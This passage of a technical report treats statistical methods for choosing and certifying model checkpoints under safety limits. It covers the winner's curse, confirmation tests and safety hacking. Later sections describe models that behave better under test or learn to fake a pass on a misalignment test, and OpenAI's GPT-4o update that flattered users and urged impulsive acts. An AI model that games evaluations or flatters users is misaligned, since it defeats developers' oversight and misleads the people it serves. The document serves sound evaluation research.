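- A more capable but infeasible candidate appears safe. The rate is *n*_i times the sum of the KL values for all the limits it breaks, because it has to get past every one of them.
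- A candidate that is both infeasible and less capable appears safe and also scores higher than *b*. The rate is the sum of the previous two.

The overall error declines at the slowest of these rates, so the best split makes the slowest rate as fast as possible. Hunter and Pasupathy prove that exactly one split does this.

If the developer in the example uses only agent tasks, which measure both task success and unauthorised actions, the best split is roughly as follows.

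| Checkpoint | How it could cause a wrong choice | Share of agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | Scoring higher than F | 1% |
| D | Scoring higher than F | 3% |
| E | Scoring higher than F | 44% |
| F | Appearing unsafe, or scoring lower than a rival | 43% |
| G | Appearing safe | 9% |
| H | Appearing safe | 1% |

An equal split would need about 3.5 times as many tasks for the same rate of decline. The weakness of this objective is that it counts releasing E as a complete failure, although E's task success is only one percentage point below F's. The rule therefore gives almost nine tenths of the tasks to these two. Even then, if they attempt separate tasks, reducing the chance of ranking them wrongly to 5% takes about 12,400 tasks each, or $100,000 in all. *Minimizing Opportunity Cost in Selecting the Best Feasible Design* (Pujowidianto, Lee and Chen, 2013) instead minimises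 opportunity cost, the performance lost through a wrong choice. This suits a developer better, because choosing E over F loses very little performance.

A candidate with two weaknesses takes few tasks to rule out. A ninth checkpoint with H's 4% rate of unauthorised actions but a task success of only 60% would need 55% as many tasks as H, because each task provides evidence against it on both counts. A simpler rule would use only the weakness that is easier to establish, and would give the new checkpoint the same share as H. When one weakness is far easier to establish than the other, the two rules give nearly the same shares.

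Solving for the exact split is laborious with many candidates. Lee, Pujowidianto and colleagues (2012), in *Approximate Simulation Budget Allocation for Selecting the Best Design*, use approximations to get a formula that is easy to compute. Pujowidianto, Hunter and colleagues (2012), in *Closed-Form Sampling Laws for Stochastically Constrained Simulation Optimization on Large Finite Sets*, show that with very many candidates, the share of tests for each one except the best is inversely proportional to a single score. For independent, normally distributed results, the score adds up how far the candidate falls short in performance and how far it exceeds each limit it breaks, measured in standard deviations. This method would suit a developer with 120 versions from several training runs, most of them clearly unsuitable. The best candidate should get far more tests than any other, but Pujowidianto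 and colleagues do not give its exact share.

### When the true rates are unknown

All these splits depend on the true failure rates, which the developer is trying to measure. The usual solution is to run a pilot, put the measured rates into the formula, run a few more tests in the resulting proportions, then update the rates and repeat. Hunter and Pasupathy prove that the estimated shares approach the best ones as the number of tests grows.

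When failures are rare, an unlucky pilot can lead the developer to misallocate the remaining tests. If a checkpoint has no failures in the pilot, its estimated rate is zero, which makes its estimated KL infinite and its share of further tests zero. This happens to G in 29% of 20-request pilots. The developer would then never test G again and would pass an unsafe checkpoint based on only 20 requests. A pilot can also overestimate a failure rate. F has three or more failures in its first 20 requests about 2% of the time, and its share then falls to a ninth or less of what it should be.

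The developer has two simple safeguards. It can add half a failure and half a success to each checkpoint's record, so that no failures in 20 requests counts as a failure rate of 2.4%, which earns a share between those of E and F. It can also guarantee each checkpoint a minimum number of tests, as the algorithm of Pujowidianto and colleagues does. Kanarios, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*, make this minimum grow with the square root of the total number of tests, so it would reach about 54 requests per checkpoint by the end of the example. They explain that a lower minimum risks settling on a split based on bad estimates, and a higher one brings the split close to equal shares.

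Solow, Szechtman and Yücesan (2021), in *Novel Approaches to Feasibility Determination*, also warn that the error in estimated rates of decline may be impossible to control unless the results have a limited range. Pass-or-fail results do, so safety tests mostly avoid this problem. The paper's method needs less frequent updating, so it could suit a developer that can't revise its plan after every batch. It tests every candidate, classifies the clear cases, calculates how many more tests each remaining candidate needs, and runs those in a second stage. In the paper's experiments, more than 90% of candidates were classified by the end of the second stage.

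The theory is also asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the budget grows without end. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (2023) argues that such rules divide the budget in the same proportions whatever its size, and tend to favour the candidates hardest to tell apart. With 500 agent tasks, for example, the developer has no real chance of separating E from F, so the 87% of tasks that the rule gives them would be better used to check their safety against the limits and rule out D.

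None of this gives the developer an error rate it can promise. Xiao, Chen and Lee (2017) note that the constrained versions of these rules improve efficiency but do not guarantee a correct selection. The developer can get a guarantee by using one of these rules only to decide which checkpoint to test next, and the betting test described earlier to decide which checkpoints pass. The guarantee holds however the developer divides its tests among the checkpoints, provided the requests are fresh. If the developer chooses a request for F after seeing that E refused it, F is more likely to refuse it too, and the bet is no longer fair.

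### Bandit formulations

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name "multi-armed bandit", after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each candidate is an arm, and each test is a pull. The goal can be to find the arm with the highest average (best-arm identification), the arms that are within the limits (feasible-arm identification), or the best arm among the feasible ones (a constrained version).

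A fixed-confidence method guarantees an error probability of at most δ, whatever the true rates are, but the number of tests it needs is unknown in advance. A fixed-budget method uses a known number of tests, but its error probability depends on the true rates. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) proves a fixed-budget guarantee that holds only if the user sets one parameter low enough for the true gaps between the models, which the user doesn't know. A developer can use such a result to understand why one method beats another, but not to show that a release decision has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

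In the fixed-confidence setting, the arguments of KL are swapped. The number of tests needed to certify a candidate is about ln(1/δ)/KL(*p*, *h*), because the developer must show that data from a source with rate *p* didn't come from one with rate *h*. For D, KL(*p*, *h*) is 0.0202. With an error allowance δ of 0.625%, the formula gives ln(160)/0.0202, or 251 requests, which matches the betting test's average of about 250. No valid method can do much better when the allowance is small.

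Some papers on "safe" bandits address a different problem, in which the tests themselves must be safe. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) gives the example of a scientist who is looking for the most effective of several drugs and must not give any patient a dangerous dose during the search. The method starts at doses known to be safe and raises them only when the data show that higher doses are safe too. With high probability, every dose tried is safe and the final choice is correct. Finding where doses become dangerous requires additional trials. Wang and colleagues contrast this with thresholding bandits, in which the experimenter may test any dose without penalty.

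Checkpoint selection is usually of the latter type, because the limits apply to the version released. A harmful reply in a closed test hurts nobody, so the developer can test G and H as much as it likes. Limits on exploration matter when the tests themselves can do damage, such as when an agent has access to live websites or the developer tries a checkpoint on some of its customers. The developer could then start with few permissions or few users, as the scientist starts with low doses.

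### Tests with different prices

In the example, a harmful request costs 4.4 cents and an agent task costs $4. Checkpoints G and H break the limits on both tests, so the developer can rule them out with either. One request gives more evidence against G than one agent task (a KL divergence of 0.00094 compared with 0.00055), and about 155 times as much per dollar. The developer should therefore rule out G and H using requests alone.

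A safe checkpoint has to pass both tests, so it has no such shortcut. But running the requests before the agent tasks still saves money. In the fixed-size design with 359 requests and 906 tasks, an average of about 4.9 of the eight checkpoints would reach the agent tasks, and the total cost would fall from $29,000 to about $18,000. No checkpoint's chance of approval would change, because the ones that drop out would have been rejected anyway.

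The order of the agent tests matters too. Suppose the developer has $10,000, enough for 2,500 agent tasks, and divides them equally among eight checkpoints. Each checkpoint gets 312 tasks, but at the earlier settings the betting test needs 335 tasks without a failure to pass a checkpoint. The developer would spend all the money and certify none. If it instead starts with the most capable checkpoint that passed the request tests and moves to the next only when that one fails, F takes about 1,250 tasks on average and E about 720, which together cost around $7,900. The error allowance already covers all eight checkpoints, so the developer may choose this order after seeing their capability scores.

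Prices can also differ between candidates, for instance when one writes much longer answers. When comparing two candidates' capability, the developer should test the cheaper one more often. For normal scores with equal variances, Kanarios and colleagues show that the number of tests for each candidate should be inversely proportional to the square root of its price per test. If one candidate costs ten times as much per test as the other, the cheaper one is tested 3.2 times as often, and the comparison costs 21% less than with equal numbers of tests. The saving can never exceed half. In an example with three candidates priced at 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the best and most expensive one accounts for 46% of the tests under a rule that ignores price and 23% under their rule.

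Tests against a safety limit are different, because results from a candidate that is cheap to test give no information about one that is expensive to test. If the developer wants the same rate of decline for both, the number of tests for each depends only on the KL divergence.

### Screening with cheap proxies

A proxy is a cheaper measurement that predicts the result of the real test. It could be a short simulated version of an agent task, or a monitor of the model's internal activity like the one Nghiem and colleagues built. The fixed-size design costs $3,640 per version, so testing all 120 versions would cost $437,000. If a proxy reduced the list to 30, the full tests would cost $109,000, plus the cost of the proxy.

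Screening can't make a false acceptance more likely as long as every checkpoint that survives it takes the full test, but it does add false rejections. If the proxy and the full test each wrongly reject a good checkpoint 10% of the time, together they reject it up to 20% of the time. This matters less when several neighbouring checkpoints are nearly as good, though a proxy that is wrong about one of them may well be wrong about them all. If the proxy uses separate data, the developer can split the error allowance among the 30 survivors instead of all 120 checkpoints.

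Using a proxy to approve a checkpoint without the full test is much riskier. A developer that relied on Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, for instance, would approve about one in twelve dangerous checkpoints.

The developer can also combine proxy scores with real ones. Tolochinsky and colleagues predict how each model would answer the questions it hasn't yet attempted, using the pattern of results from other models. Whenever they run a real question, they use the prediction's error to correct the average. The corrected score is right on average even if the predictions are poor. If predicted and actual results have a correlation of ρ, the best weighting reduces the variance to at most 1 − ρ² of its former value, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. In their experiments, treating predictions as real results did worse than using no predictions.

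The accuracy tests used questions that earlier models had already answered. The same arithmetic would apply to safety failures, but rare failures are hard to predict, and new attacks have no earlier results to predict from. If the correlation between predicted and actual results is 0.2, the variance falls by only 4%.

### Experiments with language models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how much testing a developer can skip when choosing the most capable model. They differ in what they were designed to save.

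*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic et al., 2025) describes a method that reduces human labelling. Every candidate answers every question, and people then write reference answers only for the questions on which the likely winners disagree most. This ranks models efficiently, but it is a poor way to check whether they stay within a safety limit. If all candidates comply with the same harmful request, they agree, so that request is unlikely to be selected for human review.

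Tolochinsky and colleagues reduce the number of calls to the models by always testing the one that could still plausibly be the best, judging by its corrected score plus an allowance for uncertainty. They ran 500 trials, each with 1,000 models in which the best led the second-best by one to three percentage points.

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) describes a way to save money when candidates, which are combinations of a model, a prompt and settings, cost different amounts to test. The method calculates a Gittins index for each candidate, which is how good the best alternative must be for further testing of that candidate to stop being worthwhile. The index is higher for candidates that look good, are uncertain or are cheap to test. The method tests the candidate with the highest index, and stops when the candidate with the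 highest index has already answered every question. If the money runs out earlier, it subtracts one standard deviation from each candidate's estimated score and recommends the candidate with the highest result, which guards against choosing one because of a few lucky answers.

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, compare models by head-to-head votes instead of scores. Such votes can be circular, as in one set of image tasks where Gemini 2.0 Flash usually beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. They therefore assume only that one model beats each of the others more than half the time. To eliminate a weak model, their method picks the opponent that gives the most evidence per dollar, which may be a cheap model rather than the overall winner.

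| Experiment | Candidates and data | Reported saving | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durmazkeser and colleagues | 156 models, 23 datasets | 14.9–81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative | None |
| Tolochinsky and colleagues | 2,200 models, six benchmarks | Up to 46% fewer calls than the same method without predictions, at 95% accuracy | None |
| Xie and colleagues | 103 to 1,500 configurations per task, four benchmarks | Often a near-best choice at 1–2% of the price of testing everything | None |
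| Gharat and colleagues | Real and synthetic records of pairwise votes | Lower cost than methods that ignore price | None |

The largest savings come from easier conditions than a developer's final choice. Xie and colleagues start with at least a hundred configurations, can rule out many of them with a few questions, and count a near-best choice as a success. They also used the same benchmarks to help set the parameter that controls stopping, and one of the two versions of their method takes its starting assumptions about difficulty from the scores it then estimates. The experiments by Durmazkeser, Tolochinsky and Xie all replay stored results. A developer whose last eight checkpoints come from one training run will probably save less.

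None of the four methods takes safety into account. Durmazkeser and colleagues warn that a model chosen on limited tests may fail in ways that nobody measured, especially where safety is critical. On the eight checkpoints, any of the methods would concentrate its tests on G and H, which have the highest task success, and would recommend one of them. The developer can still use these methods after the safety tests to divide the remaining capability budget among the certified checkpoints, which learn then test allows.

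## How choosing the best score misleads

When a developer chooses the checkpoint with the highest score, that score is probably too high. The checkpoint scored highest partly because it is good and partly because the test items happened to suit it, and new items are unlikely to suit it as well. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The checkpoint may still be the best one available, but its score is biased upward in a way that the score of a checkpoint chosen before testing would not be.

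### The size of the error

Suppose eight checkpoints each complete 64% of tasks, and the developer measures each one with a standard error of two points. Each score is right on average, but if the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average 1.42 standard errors above the truth. The top-scoring checkpoint would therefore typically appear to complete about 66.8% of tasks, 2.8 points more than it really does.

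| Equal candidates | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | With a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.8 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5 points |
| 120 | 2.57 | 5.1 points |

Testing all candidates on the same tasks reduces the error because some of the noise cancels. If the scores have correlation ρ, the average error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 2.8 points to 2.0. Real differences between checkpoints reduce it further, because noise is then less likely to determine which one scores highest. When E and F attempt the same 1,000 tasks, the higher score overstates the winner's true success rate by only about half a point.

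Selection biases measured failure rates in the other direction, making them too low on average. If eight checkpoints all help with exactly 5% of harmful requests and each receives 200 independent requests, the one with the fewest failures has 5.9 on average, a measured rate of 2.9%. A pass-or-fail rule can have the same effect on a single checkpoint. Checkpoint F, whose true rate is 3%, passes the test that allows up to eight failures in 359 requests about a quarter of the time, and its measured rate averages 1.9% when it passes. The limit on false acceptances still holds because its calculation accounts for this luck, but the measured rate of a checkpoint that has passed is too low on average.

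*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two errors that the winner's curse can refer to. Suppose the developer chooses E, which has a measured success rate of 66.5%, but the true rates are 64% for E and 65% for F. The score is 2.5 points above E's true rate (the selective error) and 1.5 points above the true rate of the best checkpoint, F (the global error). The one-point difference is the regret, the performance lost by not choosing F. A developer that publishes E's score should care about the selective error. Correcting the score afterwards can't reduce the regret, because the developer has still chosen E.

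### Leaderboards and self-improvement loops

Public leaderboards rank many models on the same tasks, so their top scores are subject to the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the resulting error in first-place scores on 14 benchmarks. The estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceed one point on seven benchmarks. The two largest are for benchmarks with only 50 tasks each.

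On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%. The researchers estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The leaderboard's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. When the researchers redrew the tasks at random from the existing ones, each leader came first only about 30% of the time. They could not clearly separate the top 13 entries.

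The errors are larger when a system repeatedly chooses among its own revisions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The loop used the same test items in every round, and the researchers separately measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. In a preregistered study of four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each, the loop's final score exceeded the held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when it used 16 test items and by one to five points when it used 256.

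Most of the rewrites were harmful. After the first round, only 4–39% of them improved on the current version, depending on the setting. This makes the error worse, because the loop accepts a harmful change only when noise makes it look helpful. Hu and Tang give the example of a change whose true effect is a loss of one standard error. The loop accepts it about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high.

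They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. With 16 validation items, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 18.8 points on a set of banking questions, but the real gain was 1.2. These experiments all changed instructions rather than weights, but a developer runs a similar loop when it repeatedly keeps whichever checkpoint scores best on a small set and trains it further.

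### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to test the winner on fresh items. Since these played no part in the choice, the new score is right on average. Sample splitting avoids the need for new items by choosing the winner on one half of the existing items and scoring it on the other. Cross-fitting repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two scores. This uses more of the data, but a different checkpoint may win on each half, and the average is then not an estimate of either one's score.

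Bootstrap correction uses the original results to estimate how much the winner's score is inflated. The developer draws tasks at random from those it has already run, allowing repeats, and finds which candidate scores best on them. It then calculates how far this score exceeds that candidate's original score. It repeats the whole process thousands of times and subtracts the average excess from the original winner's score. The ordinary version is unreliable when candidates are nearly tied, so Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks than the original number (268 out of 500, for example) and rescale the result. Shrinkage moves all scores towards the average of all candidates, and moves them further when the scores are noisy.

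Xu and colleagues compared these corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified. They knew each entry's true score in the simulations. The bias is the average error of the winner's score. The root mean squared error also includes random variation, so it measures how far a single estimate typically is from the true score.

| Correction | Bias (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
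|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Correction estimated from 200 random splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage removed little of the bias, presumably because the 173 entries differed widely in quality. With such a wide range, a method that uses the whole list treats most of the spread as real, although the leaders are close together. The bootstrap did best overall, but its estimate depends on how many tasks it draws. For the real SWE-bench Verified data, the estimated error for first place ranged from 1.1 to 1.9 points across the sample sizes the researchers tried.

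A fresh test with as many tasks as each simulated leaderboard would be unbiased, but its standard error would be about 1.9 points. The bootstrap may therefore come closer to the true score when estimating a single published capability score. Fresh data is still better for a safety decision, because it requires no model of how the developer chose the winner and because the developer needs a reliable upper bound on the failure rate more than a good estimate of it.

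No single correction was best in every case Berman and colleagues simulated. With two options of similar quality, cross-fitting had the least bias. When the options differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected score was best, because noise rarely changed which option scored highest. E and F differ by only about 0.02 standard deviations, so some correction is worthwhile for them.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the performance of the whole selection procedure instead of the winner's. The method starts from a fixed shortlist of prompts or programs. It repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. This suits a comparison of two ways of tuning a model but is less suited to a release decision, because the weights in its main experiments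 depend only weakly on the scores. At the same setting, F's weight would be only 1% larger than E's, so the result would be close to the plain average of the shortlist.

### The confirmation test

A confirmation test uses fresh data to decide whether to release the chosen checkpoint. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Before comparing candidates, set aside some test items that nobody uses for training, tuning or choosing.
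2. Choose one checkpoint by any method and make no further changes to it.
3. Run the held-back tests on that checkpoint alone.
4. Release it if it passes. If it fails, follow a plan written before the test.

In a confirmation test, the developer tests only one checkpoint, so it can use the full 5% error allowance without correcting for the number of candidates. The guarantee also holds however the developer chose that checkpoint. The learn-then-test method and the betting tests require the developer to follow certain rules throughout, but a confirmation test lets the developer choose the checkpoint using staff opinions, uncorrected pilot results or a budget rule with no guarantee. Choosing in these ways can result in a bad candidate, but it can't make that candidate more likely to pass.

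The method resembles a class of machine-learning procedures called Seldonian algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies one to language models. The algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, it returns "No Solution Found".

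*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposes returning "No Solution Found" when the data can't show that a solution is safe, and suggests keeping the existing system if there is one. A procedure that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the safety guarantee, so the developer also has to consider how often good candidates pass. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these algorithms can certify the solutions they return but can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained. Similarly, a confirmation test can reject a checkpoint but can't make it safer.

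In the eight-checkpoint example, a confirmation test with 359 requests and 906 agent tasks costs about $3,640, and E passes it 87% of the time. Giving F a 90% chance of passing each test would take roughly 850 requests and 1,300 tasks, at a cost of about $5,200. Testing all eight checkpoints with the same power would cost about $74,000. The developer still has to pay for the data it uses to choose a checkpoint, but it doesn't need to certify the ones it won't release.

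The 5% is the chance that an unsafe checkpoint passes, and the chance that a passing checkpoint is unsafe can be much higher. Suppose only 10% of the checkpoints a developer submits for confirmation testing are safe, and the test passes 90% of the safe ones and 5% of the unsafe ones. Of 1,000 checkpoints, 90 safe and 45 unsafe ones would pass, so a third of those released would be unsafe. The developer therefore needs to choose candidates carefully even if its confirmation test is valid.

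### Going back to the pool

When the chosen checkpoint fails, the developer will want to try the runner-up. Suppose every checkpoint it tests is exactly at the safety limit, and the results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 5% after one attempt, 9.8% after two and 14.3% after three. Buying a new test set for each attempt doesn't prevent this increase. Fixed-sequence testing can use the full 5% every time only because it stops at the first failure, whereas this developer keeps testing after one.

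The developer can allow for this by deciding beforehand how many attempts it will make and dividing the 5% chance of a false pass equally among them. With three attempts, each test that allows no failures needs 80 requests instead of 59 for the 5% limit, and 203 tasks instead of 149 for the 2% limit.

All three attempts can even use the same test set, provided the developer learns only that a checkpoint failed. Until one passes, every result is a failure, so the developer could have written down the order of its candidates in advance, and the Bonferroni correction is valid for a list fixed in advance.

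A held-back set no longer works if the developer sees which items caused the failures and trains on them, so a retrained checkpoint needs fresh tests. For example, G helps with about 11 requests in a held-back set of 181. If it always responds to a given request in the same way and the developer trains it to refuse only those 11, it passes the same set with no failures. A checkpoint at the 5% limit would have no failures on 181 new requests only 0.009% of the time, yet G still helps with 6% of requests outside the set.

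Hu and Tang also tried adding a confirmation step to their loops. Each loop chose a rewrite on half of the items and kept it only if it also did better on the other half, but it reused both halves in later rounds. With 16 items in total, these loops ended 1.6 points below the ones that kept the best score, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confirming on eight items that the loop has used many times is unlikely to help. Hu and Tang removed the bias from the reported gain by scoring the first and last versions on 64 separate items that they used for nothing else. Single estimates were still typically off by 5.7 points, down from 15.5.

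### How much data to hold back

A developer that holds back data for confirmation has less data for choosing a checkpoint. Berman and colleagues give a formula for the expected regret, which is the average loss from sometimes choosing the worse of two candidates. If the true gap is Δ and the measured difference has a standard error of *s*, the expected regret is Δ × Φ(−Δ/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Using half of the data for the choice multiplies *s* by √2. For E and F, with 1,000 shared tasks, holding back half of the tasks raises the expected regret by less than a tenth of a point of task success, from 0.25 to 0.32.

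Too little confirmation data has a much larger effect. With fewer than 59 requests or 149 agent tasks, no checkpoint can pass. So it makes sense to first make the confirmation set large enough that a checkpoint worth releasing is likely to pass, then use the rest of the budget for choosing among checkpoints.

Some of that remaining budget should go to safety. A developer that chose on capability alone would often bring G or H to confirmation and would almost always release nothing. Testing with harmful requests is cheap enough to prevent most of this. Suppose the developer gives each checkpoint 500 requests, at $22 each, and drops any checkpoint with more than 22 failures. This removes G more than nine times out of ten and F only about 3% of the time.

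### Safety hacking

The winner's curse concerns a score that is too high. A related problem arises when the developer removes unsafe options with an imperfect filter and then takes the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, looking at systems that generate *N* answers to a prompt, discard those a safety model rejects, and return the one a second model, the reward model, rates highest. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

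In one toy problem, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe answers that pass have a true quality of 0.8, and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's ratings are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe answers and 1.0 for the unsafe ones. With one sample, an answer that passes is unsafe 2.3% of the time, but with 8,192 samples, the system returns an unsafe answer 99.96% of the time.

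At 8,192 samples, about 3,200 safe answers and 80 unsafe ones pass the filter. The highest rating is typically about 1.5 among the safe answers and 2.6 among the unsafe ones, even though the unsafe answers are worse on average. Choosing at random among the answers that pass keeps the unsafe share near its starting level, so the increase in unsafe answers comes from picking the highest rating. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the unsafe answers have sufficiently more extreme ratings than the safe ones, the chance of returning an unsafe answer approaches 100% as the number of samples, *N*, grows. This can happen even if the average errors of the filter and the reward model are very small.

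The effect was much weaker with real language models. The researchers generated 256 answers from a Qwen model to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard and used another classifier to judge which were really unsafe. When a reward model chose among the answers that passed the filter, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model and the same answers and filter, it fell to 6.8%. Choosing the highest-scoring answer can therefore make the result more or less safe, depending on how the reward model ranks the unsafe answers that pass the filter.

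Extreme ratings are a minor concern when choosing among eight checkpoints, which are far fewer than 8,192 answers. Under the toy problem's settings, choosing the highest-rated of eight samples gives an unsafe answer only about 2% of the time, no more often than taking a single sample. The theory also assumes that samples are independent, which checkpoints from one training run are not.

However, if capability and unsafe behaviour rise together, choosing the best score can mislead even with few candidates. Under the obvious rule with 200 tests of each kind, G passes about 15% of the time. When it does, about seven checkpoints pass, so a developer that picked one of them at random would release G only about 2% of the time overall. A developer that could identify the most capable one would release G every time it passed, or about 15% of the time, because G really is more capable than the safe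 checkpoints.

The certification procedures prevent this amplification because they limit the chance that *any* unsafe checkpoint passes. But they protect only against sampling error. If the grader consistently misses some kind of harm, a checkpoint that causes that harm will pass no matter how many tests the developer runs, and the developer will release it if it is also the most capable.

### Selecting with a test and training against it

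A developer with a good test for misalignment could train its models to pass the test, or reserve it for choosing among finished models. These two uses can have very different results, so selection is not just a slower way of optimising for the same test.

Suppose 10% of the models a developer might train are aligned, meaning they have the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer trains models with different methods, chosen at random, until one passes, which takes between five and six attempts on average. Out of every 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so the model the developer ends up with has a 50% chance of being aligned.

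Suppose the developer instead penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. If a small change to the weights is enough for a misaligned model to pass, training will probably make that change before it improves the model's goals. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. Selection avoids this because the developer never adjusts a model to make it pass.

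How well selection works depends on how many of the candidates are aligned and how well the test distinguishes them from misaligned ones. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Combining tests can help a great deal if their errors are independent. If 10% of models are aligned, a model that passes two independent tests, each 90% accurate, has a 90% chance of being aligned.

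The 50% figure assumes that each attempt is independent, but a developer's methods usually have a lot in common. At the other extreme, either all of its models are aligned or none is, with a 10% chance that all are. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each earlier failure is evidence that the whole approach doesn't work, so the chance falls to 10% if the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to 1.2% if it comes on the third. Checkpoints from a single run are probably closer to this extreme, so the developer should count earlier failures as evidence against the checkpoint that finally passes.

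Developers also look at what failed when choosing their next method, then change the data or the training objective and try again. Over many rounds, this becomes a slow form of training against the test. It is somewhat reassuring that, in machine-learning practice, developers usually overfit the data they use for choosing much less than the data they train on. But Hu and Tang's loops show that overfitting can still happen without any weight updates.

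However, keeping a test out of training is not always best. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times as likely aligned models are to pass as misaligned ones. Training on the test usually lowers this ratio but may raise the odds before the test. For example, if 10% of models are aligned and aligned models are nine times as likely to pass, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test raised the aligned share to 60% but made the test useless, that chance would be 60%. Such an increase is more plausible if training on the test begins early, before the model has settled goals or the ability to fake a pass.

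A developer with a good test may also do better to use it on trial runs, to learn which methods produce bad models, than to discard each model that fails and try another. If it has two tests, it can use one to improve its training and keep the other for the final choice. The second test is useful only to the extent that a model trained to pass the first can still fail the second.

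## Errors that more testing does not reduce

A confirmation test on fresh data removes the luck from a checkpoint's score, but the checkpoint may still behave differently under test than in use. Suppose a candidate fails at rate *p* in use and at rate *p* − *b* under test. The difference *b*, called the evaluation bias, is positive if the candidate behaves better under test and negative if it behaves worse. As the developer runs more tests, the measured rate settles at *p* − *b*, but the developer learns nothing about *b*.

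If a checkpoint's true rate *p* is above the limit but its expected rate under test, *p* − *b*, is below it, more tests make the wrong decision more likely. In the eight-checkpoint example, G helps with 6% of harmful requests. If it helps with only 4% under test, the bias is two points. The table gives G's chance of passing three tests under this assumption. Each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a checkpoint whose rate under test is at the 5% limit.

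| Requests | Failures allowed | G passes, no bias | G passes, bias of two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 0.1% | 41% |
| 5,000 | 224 | under 0.1% | 96% |

This bias keeps the typical error of G's measured rate at two percentage points or more. An unbiased test would reach that precision with about 141 requests, so a small sample from real use can give a more accurate estimate than any number of artificial tests.

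A bias that all candidates share doesn't change their ranking, and it cancels out of a relative limit. If the bias differs between candidates, selection favours those with the largest *b*. Suppose all eight checkpoints help with 6% of harmful requests in use, but only one has the two-point bias. After 5,000 requests each, the biased checkpoint passes 96% of the time and the others almost never pass. It would also pass a confirmation test of the same kind. Mowshowitz makes a related point in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that Anthropic called a model its most aligned when the evidence showed only that it had the highest scores on automated alignment tests.

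### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The bias is largest when no test measures the behaviour, because the developer then records no failures, whatever the true rate is. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this error in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. No test measured sycophancy, and the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

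The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then had to choose between the update and the version already in service. Its review process had four main parts.

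| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

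None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers had not been explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

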